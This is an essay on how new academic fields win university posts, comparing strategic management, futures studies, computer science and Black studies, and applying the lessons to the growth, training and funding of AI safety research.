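When the ten professors met in 1970, the leading management journals rarely published articles on strategy. They now publish them regularly, and business schools across the world hire people with doctorates in the subject. The Academy's strategic management division has about five thousand members, which makes it one of the largest. Strategic management easily passes Hambrick and Chen's test for a recognised field.

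This history has all three elements. Finance and marketing professors didn't claim the firm as a whole as their subject. The accreditation rule created openings, and people who taught policy full-time had good reason to raise its status. Schendel and his colleagues then borrowed methods that other scholars trusted.

Frickel and Gross's first proposition fits less well. The policy teachers' grievance was mostly about their own low standing, and few of them were eminent scholars rebelling against the ideas of their day. The two kinds of movement may differ in this respect because a group that wants to overthrow a theory needs someone important enough to be heard, while a group that already teaches a compulsory course can earn its prestige later.

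### Two fields that began with similar advantages

Because the success of strategic management looks almost inevitable when its history is told alone, Hambrick and Chen compare it with two other business-school subjects that took shape in the same era but did less well.

International business studies how firms operate across borders. Its scholars founded an association in 1959, more than twenty years before strategic management had one, and they had a journal by 1970. Accreditors helped in 1974 by asking schools to prepare students for business worldwide as well as at home, and American companies were expanding abroad. But most schools responded by adding international material to existing courses. A finance professor could teach exchange rates, and a marketing professor could teach selling in Japan. Some universities, such as South Carolina, have an international business department, but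 more often the people who study the subject belong to management, marketing or finance departments and must satisfy their colleagues there to get tenure.

Social issues in management studies what companies owe to society and how they deal with governments, protesters and the public. The subject was topical around 1970, when Americans were arguing about pollution, civil rights and consumer safety. It already had a journal, *Business and Society*, and it got its Academy division in 1971, the same year as business policy. Accreditors also expected schools to cover the social and political setting of business. Yet Hambrick and Chen treat the division as a community that failed to win recognition.

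Barry Mitnick, who belongs to that community, writes in *The Distinction of Fields* that their assessment of social issues in management contains errors. Archie Carroll, who joined the division in 1971 and chaired it in 1976 and 1977, calls it "certainly a field at the community and administrative levels" in *Social Issues in Management* (2019). Membership figures support Carroll's claim about the community. The Academy of Management's list of its divisions, *AOM 2025 DIG Ribbons*, gives 1,929 members for social issues in management and 1,673 for international management. However, scholars can join more than one division, so a member may have only a passing interest and a career elsewhere.

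Other members are less sure of the field's standing. *Social Issues in Management as a Distinct Field* (2019) describes it as "low-paradigm", meaning that its members share few settled theories and methods, and adds that many outsiders who write about corporate responsibility don't recognise it as a field at all. Mitnick himself found that three of its research areas fall short of Whitley's strict definition. So even the people who know the field best disagree about whether it succeeded. This is a problem for Hambrick and Chen, because explaining why some fields won admission and others didn't requires knowing which ones did.

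*The Sustainability and Popularity Paradoxes of SIM Scholarship* shows that the core topics of the Social Issues in Management (SIM) division have spread throughout the Academy of Management, while the division remains poorly connected to the Academy's other divisions. *Taking Stock of SIM* (2019) suggests that the division return to its roots in ethical questions and work out what is distinctive about its approach. Both describe a division that failed to distinguish itself as its topics became popular. Scholars in strategy or organisational behaviour can now study corporate responsibility without joining the division.

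### What separates the three

The three fields fared differently because schools responded differently to the accreditors, who had asked for all three subjects. Business policy, the subject of strategic management, had its own course that no other department wanted to teach, so a school that took the rule seriously needed policy professors. International and social material could go into other professors' courses. Having a society and a journal does not explain the difference, since strategic management was the last of the three to get them.

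This shaped scholars' careers. A professor of strategy depended on the field for promotion and so had good reason to build it up. Many international business scholars could advance by impressing their finance or marketing colleagues, and working to raise the standing of international business took time away from that.

Respectable methods explain a field's admission less well than one might expect. Scholars of social issues in management also borrowed statistical methods from neighbouring fields, and produced many studies of whether responsible companies make more money. *Social Issues and Management* (Walsh, Weber and Margolis, 2003) surveyed the studies published between 1972 and 2001, along with all the empirical research that the Academy of Management published from 1958 to 2000. It concluded that management scholars had pursued society's economic objectives much more than its social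 ones. Social issues scholars had emulated their neighbours at least in part, but this doesn't seem to have won them a comparable place. It may have made things worse, since finance professors can also study whether responsible companies make more money.

A shared way of working may have helped strategic management keep its members together, but the comparison mostly points to differentiation and the career interests that go with it.

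### Futures studies by the same measure

Futures studies has trouble differentiating itself from other sciences. In *The Greatest Mystery of Futures Studies*, Virmajoki notes that another science already investigates each domain that futurists do. Demographers project populations, for instance, and climate scientists project temperatures. Futurists usually reply that they combine insights from several sciences, look further ahead, or include the views of ordinary people. Virmajoki finds some truth in each reply but thinks none gives the field its own object of study. He proposes that it study the "possibility space", the structured range of things that could happen across many domains at once.

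This may be a sound answer to the philosophical puzzle, but it would be hard to persuade a dean with it. Advocates of strategic management could point to the general manager's job, a visible subject that no other department taught. Few students come to university to learn about possibility spaces, and economists who build scenarios would say they already study them.

Mobilization in foresight went well at first, when American universities were open to experimental degrees and a society and journals appeared quickly, but that openness didn't last. Hines observes that foresight is now much stronger in American companies and public bodies than in universities, so someone who wants to practise it has little need of an academic post.

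Futures studies also lacks people whose careers depend on it. In *Futures-thinking and identity* (2010), the bibliographer Michael Marien denies that it is a field or a discipline and sorts futurists into twelve types. A few are generalists who try to see the whole picture. Many more are specialists in another subject who take an interest in its future, and the largest group is the "closet futurists", who think about the future, often very well, without identifying with futures studies. Marien thinks most contributors to the field's journals see themselves as futurists only secondarily, if at all. A geography professor who occasionally writes for *Futures* is unlikely to use her influence to get her university to hire a futurist.

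Futures studies has a mixed record on legitimacy. *A Movement Matured* (Dayé 2023) examined which works futures scholars cite together. Dayé searched a large database of journal articles for "futures studies", "futures research" and "futurology", took the 500 articles published since 2010 that the database ranked as most relevant, and kept the 37 works that at least ten of them cited. These works fell into four overlapping groups, on the field's political programme, its theory of knowledge, its methods in general and scenarios in particular. Wendell Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies* had 98 citations, and the next most cited work had 42. Dayé concludes that the field has a shared literature and a sensible division of labour, and has not split into rival sects.

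This is good evidence that futures studies has intellectual order, though Dayé's method favours that result. It counts only works that ten or more of the articles cite, which many futurists are bound to share, and so misses little-known works by isolated groups. The search terms also leave out work published under the name "foresight".

Dayé connects his findings to Frickel and Gross. He thinks futures studies began as a movement, as every science does, and remains one because its central ideas are unavoidably political. Other specialties could drop their politics once universities had accepted them. But politics can't explain why futures studies was kept out of universities, because women's studies and African American studies had openly political aims, and universities began creating degree programmes in them in the 1970s. Students were demanding those programmes, while few demanded programmes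 in futures studies.

The next table sets the four fields side by side. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Strategic management | International business | Social issues in management | Futures studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A subject that neighbours don't already cover | Yes, the firm as a whole | Partly | Partly, and less over time | Disputed |
| Outside changes that create posts | Strong, from 1969 | Weak, as existing staff took on the teaching | Weak, for the same reason | Brief, in the 1970s |
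| Members whose careers depend on the field | Most | Some | Some | Few |
| A journal | 1980 | 1970 | 1960 | 1968 |
| Methods that neighbours respect | Yes, from economics and statistics | Yes, from several disciplines | In part | Seldom |

Futures studies has a journal, which seems to matter least, but does poorly on almost every other criterion. Hambrick and Chen's theory would have predicted its fate correctly, but so would several simpler theories, including one based only on its lack of a compulsory course.

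### How far to trust the theory

Hambrick and Chen based their propositions largely on the history of their own successful field, strategic management. That field was therefore almost certain to meet the conditions they propose, and only evidence from the comparison fields can show whether any of those conditions matter.

Two comparison fields are too few to show which of the ten conditions mattered. If none of the conditions had any effect, and each of the other two fields independently had an even chance of meeting each one, both would lack any given condition a quarter of the time. On average, two or three of the ten would then seem to separate strategic management from its rivals by chance alone. The contrast between a subject with its own required course and subjects without one makes sense for other reasons, but these three cases can't establish it.

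Hindsight makes the problem worse. Frickel and Gross say that movements succeed when their framing resonates with other scholars, but it is hard to tell that a message resonated except by seeing that scholars joined. If strategic management had failed, a historian could have written that its new name sounded like consultants' jargon and put serious scholars off. Eminent critics are also easy to find after the fact, because some distinguished scholar is unhappy with the state of almost every discipline in almost every decade. Access to jobs and money is less open to this problem, because a researcher can measure it before anyone knows whether the movement will succeed.

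Frickel and Gross usefully drew on failures as well as successes, but Frickel was cautious about the evidence when Muehlhauser asked him what research he would like to see next. He said detailed case studies were still essential, but by design they do not produce general knowledge, and on their own they reveal little about the wider political and institutional forces behind a movement. He wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and types of university. He also wondered whether movements come in waves, as protests do. New interdisciplinary social sciences seemed to cluster in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, when universities started degrees in women's, African American and Chicano studies. But he hadn't yet found a systematic way to identify movements over long periods.

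If universities admit new fields in waves, that complicates the comparison with futures studies, whose American degrees also began around the 1970s. Founders may owe much of their success to the decade they work in. Those who asked for posts in 1972, when universities were willing to experiment, could have won some with arguments that would have failed in 1985.

Entrepreneurship research, which studies how people start and grow new firms, is closer to a prediction. Hambrick and Chen (2008) counted it among the communities still looking for a secure footing. Four years later, *The emergence of entrepreneurship as an academic field* (Aldrich, 2012) described an international community with departments, institutes and foundations, which had grown from isolated scholars studying small businesses. Aldrich, a sociologist who took part in this growth, credits six forces: networks among scholars,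 many more places to publish, training newcomers together instead of under a single mentor, money from large foundations, new awards for individual scholars, and globalisation, which pushed all of this further. The Academy's entrepreneurship division now has 3,499 members, well ahead of the social issues in management division.

Most of the forces Aldrich identifies are forms of mobilization, so the case gives some support to Hambrick and Chen's account. But some of them could as easily be results of growth as causes of it, since a larger field has more authors to fill journals and more people to honour with awards. Aldrich also worries about the effects of this growth, including American scholars' influence on which topics and methods others choose, the difficulty of giving entrepreneurs practical and timely advice, and a possible loss of variety in theory.

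Researchers who study protest have had the same problem with evidence. *Movement Emergence and Success* criticises the habit of studying the rare protests that grow into lasting movements, and recommends starting with every community that had a reason to protest. The study could do this because federal environmental rules made it possible to identify communities facing a risky project, whether or not anyone there objected. Academic fields have no such register. The nearest equivalent might be the Academy of Management's divisions, which range from 340 members for management history to 5,851 for organizational behavior. A researcher could record what each division had in its first five years and then see which subjects gained posts and doctoral programmes. This would require the Academy's old records, because today's list leaves out any division that has closed.

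## Teaching demand and academic jobs

Strategic management gained academic posts partly because accreditors required business schools to teach a course that no other department wanted. Computer science grew in a similar way, but on a much larger scale.

### From students to professors

A university that has to teach a subject to many students can at first borrow lecturers from neighbouring departments or hire part-time ones by the course. If the students keep coming, it usually creates permanent posts. Hiring committees then want people who know the subject well, and later people with a doctorate in it, so the larger departments start doctoral programmes. Their graduates take posts at other universities, where they set up courses and degrees that bring in more students. By then tuition fees and state budgets pay most of the salaries, and the field no longer depends on a sympathetic foundation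 or ministry.

A university that admits 4,000 students a year and requires all of them to take one course in a subject needs a hundred classes of forty. If each professor teaches four classes a year, it needs twenty-five professors. If the course is optional and eighty students choose it, the university needs only two classes, which is half a professor's teaching load. The foresight degree at Houston, with about eight graduates a year, has supported one professor.

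Existing departments can't employ everyone they train. A professor who stays in a post for thirty years and supervises one doctorate every two years will train fifteen people, and only one of them can take over the post. The other fourteen need jobs outside universities or in new departments, which a field gains only while it is still spreading.

Fellowships and short courses also train people, often faster than a doctoral programme can. A foundation can pay fifty people to study a subject for three months, and all fifty may go on to do good work in it. But this does not give universities more students to teach, so they have no new reason to create posts, and the training ends when the foundation stops paying.

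### Computer science

Computing entered American universities through mathematics and electrical engineering. According to the NYU Poly Archives' *Early Education*, some of the earliest lectures were in electrical engineering, given by people who were designing computers. Purdue's computer science department, opened in October 1962, belonged to a division of mathematical sciences. It shared a graduate committee and a doctoral qualifying exam with mathematics and statistics, according to Rice and Rosen's *History of the Department*. Its five teachers could offer more than twenty courses a year, mostly for graduate students. Undergraduates got a service course in programming, intended for students majoring in other subjects.

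Stanford founded its computer science department in 1965, and all the computing staff in mathematics moved to it, according to a Stanford timeline that the Jio Institute reproduces. Carnegie Tech, now part of Carnegie Mellon University, opened one the same year with $5 million from a Mellon foundation.

The founding professors had all trained in other subjects, because nobody in the United States had a doctorate in computer science before June 1965. The first two went to Sister Mary Kenneth Keller at the University of Wisconsin and Irving Tang at Washington University in St. Louis on the same day, according to *Communications of the ACM*. By then Purdue had hired at least nine people to teach the subject. It awarded its first two computer science doctorates in 1966, according to its *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996*.

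The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, then recommended a model bachelor's degree, Curriculum 68. Samuel Conte, who headed Purdue's department, sat on the committee that wrote it, and the committee used the bachelor's degree Purdue had approved in 1967 as one of its test beds. A college with no computer scientists could now look up what to teach and what sort of person to hire. At North Carolina State University, professors taught from IBM manuals in the department's first year. According to NC State, the department had added seventeen courses by 1970, and the number of majors rose from 49 in spring 1968 to 302 in 1973.

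The national counts come from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in computer and information sciences conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022) and two earlier editions of the same table.

| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees | Master's degrees | Doctorates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964–65 | 87 | 146 | 6 |
| 1965–66 | 89 | 238 | 19 |
| 1970–71 | 2,388 | 1,588 | 128 |
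| 1973–74 | 4,756 | 2,276 | 198 |

Computer science departments at first awarded more master's degrees than bachelor's degrees, probably because many early departments, like Purdue's, began with graduate students. The number of bachelor's degrees awarded each year then grew 27-fold in six years. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, it doubled again in the next three years while the number of doctorates rose by only about half, so departments could not train teachers as fast as student numbers grew.

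Rice and Rosen write that almost every computer science department had unfilled posts throughout the 1970s, and that many large companies were short of the same people. Such a shortage is unusual for an academic subject, and it made a doctorate in computer science a very safe investment.

Universities were competing for computer science professors while many of their other staff doubted that the subject was a science. Many scientists and engineers knew computing only through Fortran, the usual language for scientific calculation, and assumed it was only programming. Purdue's department consistently ranked in the American top ten but still had to keep defending its value to the rest of the university. Hambrick and Chen count legitimacy among the things a new field needs to win admission, but heavy teaching demand seems to let a field earn respect later.

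Demand could also exceed what a department could handle. About 80 to 100 new students a year chose computer science at Purdue in the early 1970s, and more than 500 did in autumn 1981. The administration offered extra posts, but the department couldn't fill the ones it already had, so classes grew. One final-year course had about 150 students and a half-time grader, and some teaching assistants had 160 to 180 students each. By 1985 the number of new students had dropped to a little over 300, but the department did not shrink with it. It moved into its own building that year, and its research funding rose from $447,000 in 1980 to $3.6 million in 1989.

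Computer science enrolment is falling again, but the discipline is large enough to lose many students before anyone questions its existence. American students earned 51,696 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science has highest increase in bachelors earners*. The Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 enrolment in the subject was falling while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose. The departments in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* (2025) had 3 percent fewer bachelor's students and 25 percent fewer master's students than a year earlier. They also lost tenure-track professors at every rank, although they expected to hire more assistant professors the following year.

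### What made other fields grow or shrink

Of the fourteen new fields that established themselves in American four-year colleges between 1970 and 2006, only computer science and communications spread to at least half of those colleges. Large universities were the most willing to try new fields, presumably because they had enough students to fill the classes.

In their study of market forces, Brint and colleagues used the catalogues of 286 American colleges to count the departments, schools and degree programmes in each field in 1980, 1990 and 2000. They then used rank correlation to test whether the fields that spread most also had the fastest growth in degrees, salaries, federal research money or donations. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the fields in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

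| What grew | Number of fields compared | Rank correlation with the field's spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degrees awarded | 87 | 0.62 |
| Donations of $100,000 to $1 million, in dollars | 22 | 0.57 |
| Donations of $1 million or more, in dollars | 22 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| National Science Foundation spending | 20 | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Median income in matching occupations | 53 | 0.10 (not significant) |

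The donation figures cover only 1990 to 2000, and the others cover both decades. Pharmacy illustrates the weak effect of salaries. The median income of pharmacists with degrees rose by 57 percent after inflation, while the number of pharmacy units in the sample fell from 52 to 40. But colleges may respond to salaries slowly, since growth in graduates' salaries in the 1980s predicted which fields spread in the 1990s (correlation 0.40).

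The strong result for degrees is partly built in, since a college can't award degrees in a subject until it has a programme. Brint and colleagues accept that students and colleges probably influence each other, but think colleges mostly follow students. Growth in degrees during the 1980s predicted the spread of fields during the 1990s, with a correlation of 0.49, which makes their view more plausible. But a field that grew steadily for some other reason would show the same pattern.

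Teaching demand does not easily explain the growth of women's and gender studies. The field had 47 units in the sample in 1980 and 170 in 2000, but colleges nationwide awarded only 763 bachelor's degrees in it in 2000. That is fewer than five per unit, even counting only the units in the sample. Computer science had 274 units in the same sample and awarded 35,713 degrees nationwide. Most women's studies programmes can't have had enough majors to justify a separate staff, and many operated without one.

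An interdisciplinary field can gain many degree programmes without gaining many teaching posts of its own. Monson and Kenyon (2018), in *Beyond Scavenger Hunts and Guided Expeditions*, summarise a 2009 count by Brint's group of about forty fields that colleges typically organise as interdisciplinary programmes, including environmental, ethnic and urban studies. The number of degree-granting programmes in these fields grew by nearly 250 percent between 1975 and 2000, while undergraduate enrolment grew by 18 percent. But a later survey by Knight and colleagues, of 408 interdisciplinary programmes at 37 liberal arts colleges, found that in more than half of them, most of the teachers held their posts outside the programme. In nearly a quarter, students could finish the degree without taking any of the programme's own courses.

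If an environmental studies degree consists of courses in biology, economics and politics, its students help to justify posts in those subjects. The programme can be popular for decades without creating a job for anyone with a doctorate in environmental studies. A dean can also close it cheaply, because the professors go on teaching in their own departments.

Established disciplines can lose students too. *Declining Academic Fields in U.S. 4-Year Colleges and Universities, 1970-2006* (Brint, Proctor and colleagues, 2012) found 22 fields that shrank, most of them basic subjects in the arts and sciences. The study counted a programme only if students had graduated from it, according to the press account *Traditional Language Programs Have Declined Steadily Over Decades*. The share of colleges offering a German major fell from almost 44 percent in 1970 to just under 27 percent in 2006 (GOOD),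 although German had doctorates, journals and a long scholarly tradition throughout. Secretarial science, a practical subject with much less prestige, fell from 16.7 percent of colleges to 1.2 percent (The Daily Princetonian, 2011). Larger, higher-status colleges were less likely to drop fields, so a field with posts at those colleges has some protection from students' changing tastes.

Some fields lose departments only because researchers reorganise. In the market study, zoology fell from 24 departmental units to 9, while molecular and cell biology grew from 8 to 22. Biologists still studied animals but had regrouped by life process instead of type of organism.

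### How many people work on AI safety

AI safety has grown fast with hardly any teaching demand of its own. By one count of the field's organisations, about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, and the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy from about 100 to 500. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety.

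These numbers are rough, with errors in both directions. The list leaves out many Chinese groups and people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, including many academics. It counts ten technical researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre put the number at about eighteen. It also counts 25 people working on AI safety at a Cambridge institute, though perhaps a quarter of them work on advanced AI, and it includes Apart Research twice. Critics of the count thought the omissions outweighed the overcounting, so 1,100 is probably too low.

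Only about 130 of the 620 technical AI safety workers active in 2025 were in university groups. Most of these groups consist of one professor with students and assistants, and the professors belong to departments such as computer science, statistics and physics. A group like this can end when its leader leaves. New York University's Alignment Research Group started in 2022 and had closed by the end of 2024, after its founder, Sam Bowman, went to work for Anthropic.

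Counts of research papers are more recent and give a somewhat different picture. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, using titles and abstracts. It labeled 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3 percent) as AI safety in 2019 and 999 of 11,979 (8.3 percent) in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The category has fuzzy boundaries and includes much work on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and on resisting malicious inputs.

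Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the others presumably came from people with ordinary jobs in universities and companies. If so, computer science teaching already pays for a good deal of AI safety research, much as sociology departments pay for demography.

### Fellowships

MATS, the Berkeley fellowship, was the main organisation behind 48 of the papers classed as AI safety at those conferences since 2019, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind led 42 but had at least one researcher on 107. MATS's record is remarkable for a programme that had about twenty staff and keeps most of its fellows for only a few months.

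Former fellows mostly go to AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Some start organisations, as Marius Hobbhahn did with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Some later return as mentors and train new fellows, so the field has its own training cycle. But tuition doesn't pay for any of it, and each round needs new money from a funder.

Other programmes train people who already have academic posts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026) offers fifteen to twenty political scientists and other social scientists monthly online sessions, a conference in Oxford in October 2026, the chance to win seed grants, and course buyouts, which pay a university to release a professor from teaching. The fellows need no background in AI. This is a cheap way to add tenured researchers, since their universities pay their salaries and no one has to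 create a post. But buyouts reduce the time professors spend teaching, and a new field also needs them to teach. The programme may do more for AI safety in the long run if its fellows start courses in the field at their own universities.

### Doctorates and degrees

Universities have begun to offer doctoral training in AI safety. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, funded by the British government's research funding body, UKRI, takes four years full-time and draws students from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics. The first students were due to start in 2024–25, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*, and the centre invited applications for its next funded places, starting in September 2026. York's advertisement for a law studentship, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence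 (AI)* (2025), describes the programme as Britain's first multidisciplinary doctorate devoted solely to AI safety.

King's College London leads a second British centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, with Imperial College London. The centre's *PhD programme* concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents what a system knows as explicit rules and logical statements so that researchers can prove things about its behaviour. This approach to safety is very different from most current research on large language models.

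The professors who run such programmes hold their posts in older subjects. York's AI lead, Richard Wilson, heads a research group in the computer science department (University of York, *Posts tagged with SAINTS CDT*, 2025). York's first full-time students should finish around 2028, and their job search will be a good test of whether AI safety has an academic job market. A graduate with a law background who wants to stay in a university will probably apply to law schools, and will have to persuade lawyers that the thesis is good legal research. Demographers likewise have to persuade sociologists that their work is good sociology. Companies and government institutes may well want these graduates more than universities do.

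Undergraduate degrees are appearing too, mostly in philosophy. Daily Nous' *AI & Philosophy Degree Programs*, a post on a news site for philosophers, describes a major on AI, consciousness and ethics that Arizona State University plans to launch in autumn 2027. One of the philosophers developing it gave the growing demand for people to work on "alignment in tech" as a reason. Readers added others:

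- The University of Maryland expected its philosophy department to open a major in human-centred AI in autumn 2026.
- The University at Buffalo has two degrees that combine AI with philosophy, each with around twenty credits of technical classes.
- King's College London has a joint degree in AI and philosophy, and Umeå University in Sweden has had one since 2024.

These degrees cover much more than safety. They could still create teaching jobs for people who study safety, but the departments will mostly hire philosophers. One reader thought the degrees would ruin philosophy, and another thought some departments were just trying to survive, which is how many new programmes begin.

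### A required course

Computer science is probably the largest source of teaching demand within reach. Departments in the Computing Research Association's latest Taulbee survey awarded 45,932 bachelor's degrees in a year. If each of those students had to take one AI safety course, in classes of fifty, the departments would need about 920 classes a year. At four classes per professor, that is about 230 full-time teachers, more than all the people at universities in the 2025 headcount, including students.

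Such a rule might not produce 230 specialists. When accreditors asked business schools for international content, most schools gave the work to the finance and marketing professors they already had. Computer science departments could easily do the same with safety, particularly now that their enrolments are falling and a new course has to compete with old ones. Any professor of machine learning can teach a few weeks on how models fail. Departments would have more reason to hire specialists if the course needed skills that most of their staff lack, such as designing tests for deception or judging whether a company's safety case is sound.

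Employers could also create demand. Brint and colleagues found that academic fields tracked the growth of matching occupations most closely when between half and four fifths of the workers already had degrees (a correlation of 0.57). Accounting and social work were in this range in 1980. They concluded that colleges like to add courses for occupations in which a degree is common but not yet universal. AI safety research is a small occupation, and nearly everyone in it already has a degree in something else. Auditing AI systems could employ many more people. If governments required companies to use qualified auditors, universities would have a reason to teach AI auditing and to hire people to teach it.

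## Who pays, and what happens when they stop

A field without enough students to pay for its professors depends on patrons, mostly foundations, governments and companies. AI safety is still in that position.

### Four features of funding

A field's future depends on how much funding it receives, how many independent funders it has, how long they commit to supporting it, and whether their money pays for projects or permanent posts.

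The number of patrons affects how much a field can lose at once. If each patron has a one-in-ten chance of stopping within two years, a field with a single patron has a one-in-ten chance of losing all its funding. With five patrons who give equal amounts and decide independently, that chance falls to one in 100,000. The average loss is a tenth of the money in both cases, but a field can survive losing a fifth of its budget much more easily than losing all of it. This protection depends on the patrons being independent, and donors who all made their fortunes from shares in the same few companies may all stop in the same month.

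The length of a grant affects who joins a field. An American doctorate usually takes at least five years, so a two-year grant can't pay for a whole one. People with other good options may not want a career that depends on a grant being renewed.

A project grant pays for staff and equipment until it runs out, whereas a tenured post outlasts the patron's interest. A patron can create such a post by endowing a chair, which means giving enough money for the investment income to pay a professor indefinitely. If the post costs $200,000 a year and the university spends 4 percent of the endowment annually, the chair needs $5 million. Twenty million dollars might pay a hundred people for two years and leave nothing for the third, or it would endow four professors whose successors would still be training students fifty years later.

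### Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences division. Weaver thought biology was ready for the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry, and he steered the division's money towards that work. In the foundation's annual report for 1938 he called it "molecular biology". The historian Lily Kay estimates in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959, which would be several hundred million dollars today.

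The grants paid for X-ray equipment, ultracentrifuges, assistants and fellowships. Many went to scientists who already had secure posts, such as the chemist Linus Pauling at Caltech. Universities paid the professors' salaries, so a professor whose grant ended lost equipment and assistants but kept the job.

Max Perutz, an Austrian student at Cambridge, had no such post when he began using X-rays in 1937 to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. His family could no longer support him after Germany annexed Austria, and a Rockefeller grant paid for his work from 1939. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a unit for him and John Kendrew in 1947, and Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA there in 1953. Perutz worked out the structure of haemoglobin in 1959, twenty-two years after he started.

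Weaver retired that year, and the foundation had already moved much of its interest to agriculture. This had little effect on molecular biology, because governments, which had much more money, were already funding it. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health rose from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966.

Weaver liked to point out that fifteen of the eighteen scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work on the molecular biology of the gene between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller money, on average about nineteen years earlier. This is good evidence that he could spot talent but weaker evidence that the field needed him, since some of these people would have found support elsewhere. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation's part had been exaggerated. She noted that it had turned down a plan for a Cambridge institute from the biochemist Joseph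 Needham and his friends, whose theoretical approach did not fit Weaver's preference for tools from physics.

### Black studies and the Ford Foundation

Black studies, the study of the history, culture and politics of people of African descent, entered American universities through student protest. San Francisco State College founded the first department in 1968, after almost two years of protests and strikes. Noliwe Rooks, who wrote *White Money/Black Power* (2006), says in an interview that more than 500 programmes opened within a year of the first (*Book reveals influence of white philanthropy*, Princeton Weekly Bulletin, 2006).

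Guy-Sheftall's *Sustaining Black Studies* reports that the Ford Foundation made its first ten grants to Black studies in 1969, five of them to historically Black colleges. Ford was changing direction quickly. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, had become its president in 1966. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970.

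*Inclusive Scholarship* (Griffin, 2007), a retrospective that Ford published, reports that from 1988 the foundation gave leading departments $300,000 each over three years. In the twenty-five years to 2007, its grants to the field came to almost $31 million, or about $1.2 million a year. Ford concentrated on a core group that included Cornell, Harvard, Yale and Berkeley, and most other programmes had to rely on their universities for money. An even division among the more than 400 programmes that Guy-Sheftall counts would have given each about $3,000 a year.

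In *Activism and the Academy*, the sociologist Fabio Rojas (2016) reports that the overwhelming majority of the Black studies programmes founded in the late 1960s and early 1970s still exist. A passage from his history of the field, *From Black Power to Black Studies* (2007), quoted in Econlib's *Just Plain Good* (2007), suggests why. When programmes declined in the 1980s, universities kept listing them in course catalogues and giving them minimal resources. A company might have quietly closed such a unit, but a university finds it harder to drop a degree it has advertised.

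Independent organisations did much worse. Activists founded Malcolm X University in North Carolina and Nairobi College in Palo Alto, and neither survived more than a few years. In 1969 Ford gave Yale $184,000 for its programme and helped to fund the new Institute of the Black World in Atlanta, which some scholars consider the most progressive model the field produced. The institute ran out of money and closed in the 1980s. Yale could pay its own professors, and its programme became a department and began awarding doctorates in 2000.

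Ford's officers disagreed about what to fund. In February 1969 F. Champion Ward, a vice president, advised Bundy against separate departments for which only Black scholars were thought qualified, because he feared that such a department would become "a cultural war camp". The economist Arthur Lewis, whom Bundy consulted, urged Ford to support programmes that enrolled white as well as Black students and met the standards of the traditional disciplines. Another officer, Roger Wilkins, wanted Ford to fund at least two institutions where Black scholars would define the field for themselves. Griffin concludes that Ford followed Lewis's advice for the next thirty years.

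The critic Robert Allen complained as early as 1974 that funders could cripple radical departments just by paying for others. *Politics and Power*, an essay from the African American Intellectual History Society, makes a similar charge. Rooks thinks the damage is still visible, because Ford treated Black studies as a way to integrate campuses, and administrators still treat it as a way to recruit Black staff and students.

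Ford influenced which programmes became prestigious. Its effect on the field's politics is harder to judge, because universities pushed in the same direction. Rojas notes that universities rejected proposals for community control and that many of the early activist professors could not get tenure. Ford did not always get its way. Nathan Huggins, the historian it commissioned to review the field in 1982, preferred programmes that shared professors with older departments and did not recommend separate posts. Yale's programme, one of his models, later became a department.

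### MacArthur leaves nuclear policy

Many people who work outside government to prevent nuclear war have no university supporting them. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* describes a community of policy-minded academics, activists and analysts at nonprofits, funded mainly by the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and, from 1981, the Ploughshares Fund. He credits scholars at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution with working out how to secure Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart.

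MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades, including $100 million between 2015 and 2020. In February 2021, a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants ending in 2023, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. It explained in MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had allowed. The goals were ambitious, and research groups could do excellent work without bringing them closer.

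In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated how much funding the field would lose with MacArthur's exit. Private donors were giving about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. A newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give about $10 million a year, so the net loss would be only about $5 million. Toma, who had spent more than fifteen years in philanthropy, still predicted with very high confidence a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". MacArthur's grants were large and flexible and ran for several years, and some recipients had few other major funders.

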